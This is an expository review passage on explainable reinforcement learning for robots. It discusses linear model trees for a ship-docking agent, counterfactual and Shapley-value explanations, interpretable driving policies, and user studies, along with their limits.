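Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, trained a *linear model tree* to imitate an agent that docks a ship. The agent had learned in a simulation of Trondheim harbour, over about six million steps, to bring the ship to its berth from up to 400 metres away. Its inputs include the ship's position relative to the berth, the ship's speed and the nearest obstacle. Each test in the tree checks one input, as in an ordinary decision tree, but each leaf contains a weighted sum of the inputs for every control. The agent steers the ship, and the tree runs alongside to explain the agent's decisions.

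The explanation gives each input f a share of the credit for a control:

I_f = w_f x_f / Σ |w_j x_j|

where x_f is the input's value, w_f is its weight in the current leaf and the sum covers all inputs. In an invented example, a leaf sets a thruster's force to 0.5 × distance − 4 × speed + 10. At a distance of 20 and a speed of 2, the two inputs contribute 10 and −8, so their shares are 10/18 = 0.56 and −8/18 = −0.44. The constant 10 gets no share, although it adds as much force as the distance does. If a leaf contains only a constant, there is no explanation at all. The formula also ignores the tests that led to the leaf.

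Another weakness is that the formula gives no credit to an input with a value of zero, however strongly the ship would react if that value changed. When the ship had reached its berth, the tree gave most of the credit to the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle. The researchers considered this correct because these inputs were among those that changed most. But the distances to the berth were then close to zero, so the formula would have given them little credit even if they strongly affected the ship's actions.

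The first tree had 681 leaves. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) made the trees smaller and more accurate in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* by fixing the order of the tests. The tests first cover the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then the nearest obstacle and finally the speeds. The table gives the average error for the five controls as a percentage of each control's range.

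| Tree | Leaves | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | 681 | 7.6–9.3% |
| Second paper, tests in any order | 467 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Second paper, tests in a fixed order | 312 | 1.3–2.2% |
| Second paper, tests in a fixed order | 100 | 1.8–2.7% |

The two papers used different test episodes, so the fairest comparison is among the last three trees. Even the smallest of these is too large to understand as a whole, according to the researchers, although a person can follow one branch.

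Small average errors can matter close to a quay. When the first tree steered the ship itself, it failed about 3% more often than the network. The tree and the network differed most in episodes where the network failed, so the explanations are probably least accurate after a crash, when an investigator would need them most. The researchers suggest that a large difference between the tree and the network could trigger an alarm for a human overseer, which would be useful even if nobody read the explanations.

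The second paper proposes different displays for different users. A developer can study graphs of every input and control without time pressure. A seafarer has to decide quickly whether to take over, and already has other instruments to watch. The seafarer's display therefore combines the inputs into four groups: distance to the berth, speed, obstacle and heading. It adds up each group's importance across all five controls, ignoring plus and minus signs, so a seafarer can see that speed mattered but not whether it made the agent push forwards or backwards. The researchers did not test either display on users.

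### Counterfactuals in a fraction of a second

Gjærum and colleagues use the same kind of tree to find counterfactual explanations. With continuous controls, almost any change in the state changes the action slightly, so the method looks for a small change in the state that leads to a large change in the action. It works as follows:

1. Find the leaf that contains the current state x. Order all leaves by how many tests lie between them and this leaf in the tree.
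2. Starting with the nearest leaf, search within its boundaries for the state x′ with the lowest score z.
3. Give x′ to the original network and record the action it chooses.
4. Present the changes in state and action as the explanation. Continue with the next leaf if the user wants more than one.

The score is

z = |x − x′| − (y − y′)² + c

where y is the action in the current state, y′ is the tree's action in the new one and c is the number of inputs that changed. The paper prints a minus sign before the last term, apparently by mistake, because this would reward explanations that change more inputs. In an invented example, one candidate changes a single input by 0.2 and the action by 0.5, so its score is 0.2 − 0.25 + 1 = 0.95. Another changes two inputs by a total of 0.3 and the action by 0.9, for a score of 0.3 − 0.81 + 2 = 1.49. The method prefers the first because it is simpler, although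 the second changes the action more. A user can also ask why the agent did not take a particular action, and the method then looks for a state in which the action would be close to that one.

The third step is the best part of the design. The tree is used only to suggest a state, and the action comes from the network, so the explanation is always true of the network. It may still not be the best explanation, because two almost identical states can be far apart in the tree if they fall on opposite sides of its first test, and the search may then miss the closest counterfactual. Where the tree is inaccurate, the network's action may also hardly differ from the original one.

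#### Impossible states

A loan applicant can use a counterfactual to decide what to change. Gjærum and colleagues argue that this does not apply to a robot's state, and that it matters more whether the counterfactual state is physically possible.

A simulated pendulum that an agent has to balance upright illustrates the problem. The agent observes the coordinates of the free end, x and y, and the speed of rotation. If the pendulum has a length of 1, then x² + y² must equal 1. This holds at x = 0.6 and y = 0.8, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Changing only x to 0.3 gives 0.73, which would require a shorter pendulum. If y stays the same, the only other possible value of x is −0.6, the mirror image. Preferring simple explanations, which change few variables, therefore leads directly to states the pendulum cannot be in.

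Replacing the two coordinates with the pendulum's angle solved the problem. Developers can also add the equation to the search as a constraint. Both solutions are harder to apply to the docking ship, because its inputs depend on each other in more complicated ways and developers may not know all the dependencies.

#### Is this real time?

In simulated tests on 250 states per task, an explanation took an average of 0.21 seconds for the pendulum and 0.036 seconds for the ship. The fastest version of RACCER took 35 seconds in Gajcin and colleagues' bike-sharing simulation. The tasks are different, but the gap is large enough to matter to someone steering a ship. RACCER has the advantage of returning only states the agent can reach.

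The times do not include how long an operator takes to read the explanation. The researchers presented the ship's counterfactuals as a table because there were too many inputs and controls to describe easily in a sentence. An operator may need much longer to understand the table than the computer needs to produce it. The researchers left user tests for future work.

### A real robot arm and a lever

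Remman and Lekkas explained an agent that controlled a physical robot arm. The arm had to move a lever from one random angle to within about 1.4 degrees of another. The agent observed 20 numbers, including the arm's joint angles and speeds, the distance from the gripper to the lever's base, and the lever's current and desired angles. It controlled three joints and the gripper.

The agent trained for 1,500 episodes in a fast simulator and 300 in a slower, more accurate one, but never on the real arm. The reward was −1 at every step until the lever reached the desired angle, so the agent learned little from early failures. The researchers therefore also stored each attempt as if an angle the lever had reached had been the goal, a technique called hindsight experience replay.

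They then ran five test episodes in each simulator and on the real arm. The agent moved the lever smoothly in both simulators. On the real arm, it moved the lever too far in three of the five episodes. In one of these, it tried to correct the mistake but grasped too low, at the lever's base. Remman and Lekkas suspect that the simulators misrepresented the lever's friction and dimensions.

To explain the agent, Remman and Lekkas calculated Shapley values for one hardware episode, using the other four as background data. The current and desired lever angles received the most credit, followed by the distances between the gripper and the lever's base. The joint angles received little, although the agent's actions move these joints, possibly because the software treats the inputs as independent when the gripper's position in fact depends on the joint angles. Remman and Lekkas found it difficult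 to say whether the results should increase or decrease trust in the agent.

The lever moved too far in some episodes, but not in the one that was explained. Even if it had, Shapley values could not have identified friction as the cause, because they divide credit among the agent's inputs and friction was not one of them. They might have shown which inputs led the agent to grasp too low.

#### Two versions of the same explanation

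Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, investigated the joint angles further. They reduced the inputs to eight and collected 15 episodes on the real arm. They compared ordinary Shapley values with a causal version that also counts an input's effects on other inputs. For example, moving a joint moves the gripper, which can move the lever. The researchers had to specify the order of these effects themselves.

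The researchers examined three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. The causal version generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and the ordinary version gave more to the distances between gripper and lever. While the arm was pulling, the ordinary version gave these distances over half of the total credit for three of the four actions. When the arm grasped the lever, the causal version gave the lever's angle the least credit overall, which the researchers found odd because the agent needs to know where the lever is.

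They conclude that causal information can bring explanations closer to human intuition, but that does not make the explanations more faithful. The causal version can attribute information to joint angles when the network gets it from the distances, while the ordinary version can test the network on impossible arm positions. Researchers could test this more directly by giving the agent false joint angles but correct distances and checking whether it could still move the lever. Neither paper reports such a test, which researchers could safely try in a simulator first.

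### Readable policies for driving

A robot can also use a policy that needs no separate explanation. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained decision trees directly on driving tasks. The training method resembles SYMPOL's, but each leaf contains a weighted sum of a few inputs, so the output can vary continuously. The developer chooses in advance how many inputs a leaf may use. For example, one leaf might calculate the steering angle from only the car's distance to the centre of the lane.

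The researchers tested the trees on six simulated tasks, four of which involved driving. The trees matched or outperformed the other methods, by up to 33% in driving, and had 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks. The researchers also ran a demonstration with 14 physical robot cars and displayed one car's policy as it drove. The demonstration shows that a readable policy can control a real vehicle, but not whether the display helped anyone.

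A longer paper, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), adds simulations based on the lanes of two American motorways and proves that the time needed to verify a tree grows only in proportion to the tree's size. In a study, 34 participants rated the trees as easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. That standard is easy to beat, since hardly anyone can work through a neural network by hand.

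Methods that succeed in driving may not work as well on other robots. On BipedalWalker, the Voronoi method's readable copy earned over a quarter less return than the network it was copied from.

### Teaching people what a robot will do

Narayan addressed the second premise by trying to teach people to predict robots. The idea came from mathematics lessons in which students find and correct mistakes in worked examples. Despite the thesis's title, both "robots" were agents in small grid worlds. One delivered a package and could detour around mud. The other could pick up a skateboard to save energy.

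The study had 39 participants in three groups. Everyone watched the agents take their best routes and then answered practice questions. The 14 people in the control group predicted the agent's route in a new grid. Another 13 did the same and explained their predictions. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and gave the correct route. Narayan chose wrong routes that were common answers in an earlier study, such as driving through mud because the penalty seemed low. Mud appeared as plain yellow squares, so participants had to learn its penalty from the agent's behaviour. This avoids a weakness of studies with Pac-Man, where people already know the game.

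Participants took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 of them returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second one. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the control group got worse. Narayan interprets this as better retention, but the difference in correct predictions was far from significant (p = 0.59). With only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

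### Are robots a better test?

These studies only partly support a move to robots. Much of the work took place in simulations that leave out the difficulties of real robots. The pendulum is a textbook control task. The docking simulator omits external forces such as gusts of wind, and the agent's reward does not account for the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. The experiment with a physical lever was also simplified, since the lever was fixed to the same wooden board as the arm and the researchers measured the distance between them by hand.

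Experiments on real robots are also slow. *SO-101 Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for robot arms, describes one real trial that took 9.2 minutes. At that pace, the 45 trials it used for each policy would take almost seven hours. The best system succeeded in 29 of its 45 trials and another in 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Researchers who wanted to compare explanations on hardware would face the same problem and would also have to recruit people.

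Someone often has to supervise the robot as well. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a four-legged research robot, reports five learning runs in which people had to stop the robot when a cable became tangled in its legs. This happened more often with less capable policies, so comparing good and bad agents takes extra work. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) adds that many earlier experiments on real robots are hard to reproduce because they used custom hardware or proprietary software.

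A simulator may be good enough for some questions. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot, even though they had trained only on simulated demonstrations. But the ranking was by success rate, and the benchmark did not test explanations. A policy could succeed equally often in both settings but fail for different reasons.

Morgenstein (2026) argues in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, from experience with the humanoid robot Apollo, that making a simulator more accurate can make learning harder, because realistic constraints discourage an agent from exploring. Morgenstein proposes adding a second simulation stage between initial training and the real robot. Remman and Lekkas also used two simulators. If an agent keeps learning in the second simulator, an explanation produced in the first may no longer describe its behavior.

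#### Robots can be easier to explain

Some features of robots make explanation easier. The arm in the second lever study had eight inputs with clear physical meanings, whereas an Atari agent normally receives 28,224 pixel values. Eight inputs form only 256 groups, so a computer can check every group when calculating Shapley values. A method that succeeds on such an arm might fail on Atari, or on a robot that relies on cameras.

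A robot can also explain itself through movement. Baier and colleagues describe research on robots that move in ways that reveal what they intend to do or what they are unable to do. For example, an arm could curve clearly towards one of two cups so that a person nearby knows early which one it will take. Other methods switch between explaining the overall task and explaining a particular motion. Researchers have little reason to study either kind of explanation with Atari agents.

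Baier and colleagues want reinforcement learning, planning and robotics to share ideas, and argue that any explanation method from one of these areas could in principle apply to the others. They do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on robots. The docking studies suggest that transferring a method can take a lot of work. The researchers had to adapt existing tree and counterfactual methods to several continuous controls, and the counterfactuals could still be physically impossible.

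### Realistic tasks without a robot

There are also alternatives to games outside robotics. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) cites work on agents for traffic signals, power-grid emergencies and air traffic control. Gajcin and colleagues focus on self-adaptive systems, which change their behaviour as conditions change, such as those that cool data centres or manage servers. Mistakes in these systems can be expensive, and many of the users are not programmers.

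They built their software library, EARL, because they saw that researchers had tested counterfactuals for agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. It contains the four methods from their bike-sharing test and lets developers switch between them without rewriting the agent. It also measures how long explanations take and whether they are plausible. One method, GANterfactual-RL, originally worked only on images, so they adapted it to lists of measurements. For RACCER, they had to modify the bike-sharing simulator so it could restart from any state.

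The bike-sharing task also shows that a realistic subject does not guarantee useful explanations. The agent loses 100 points for every missing bike and 0.01 points for every bike it moves. Unless the extra bike prevents a shortage, moving five bikes instead of four lowers the agent's score by only 0.01 points, yet the test counted these as different actions. The manager of a bike-sharing scheme would more likely ask why the agent took bikes from one station and not another.
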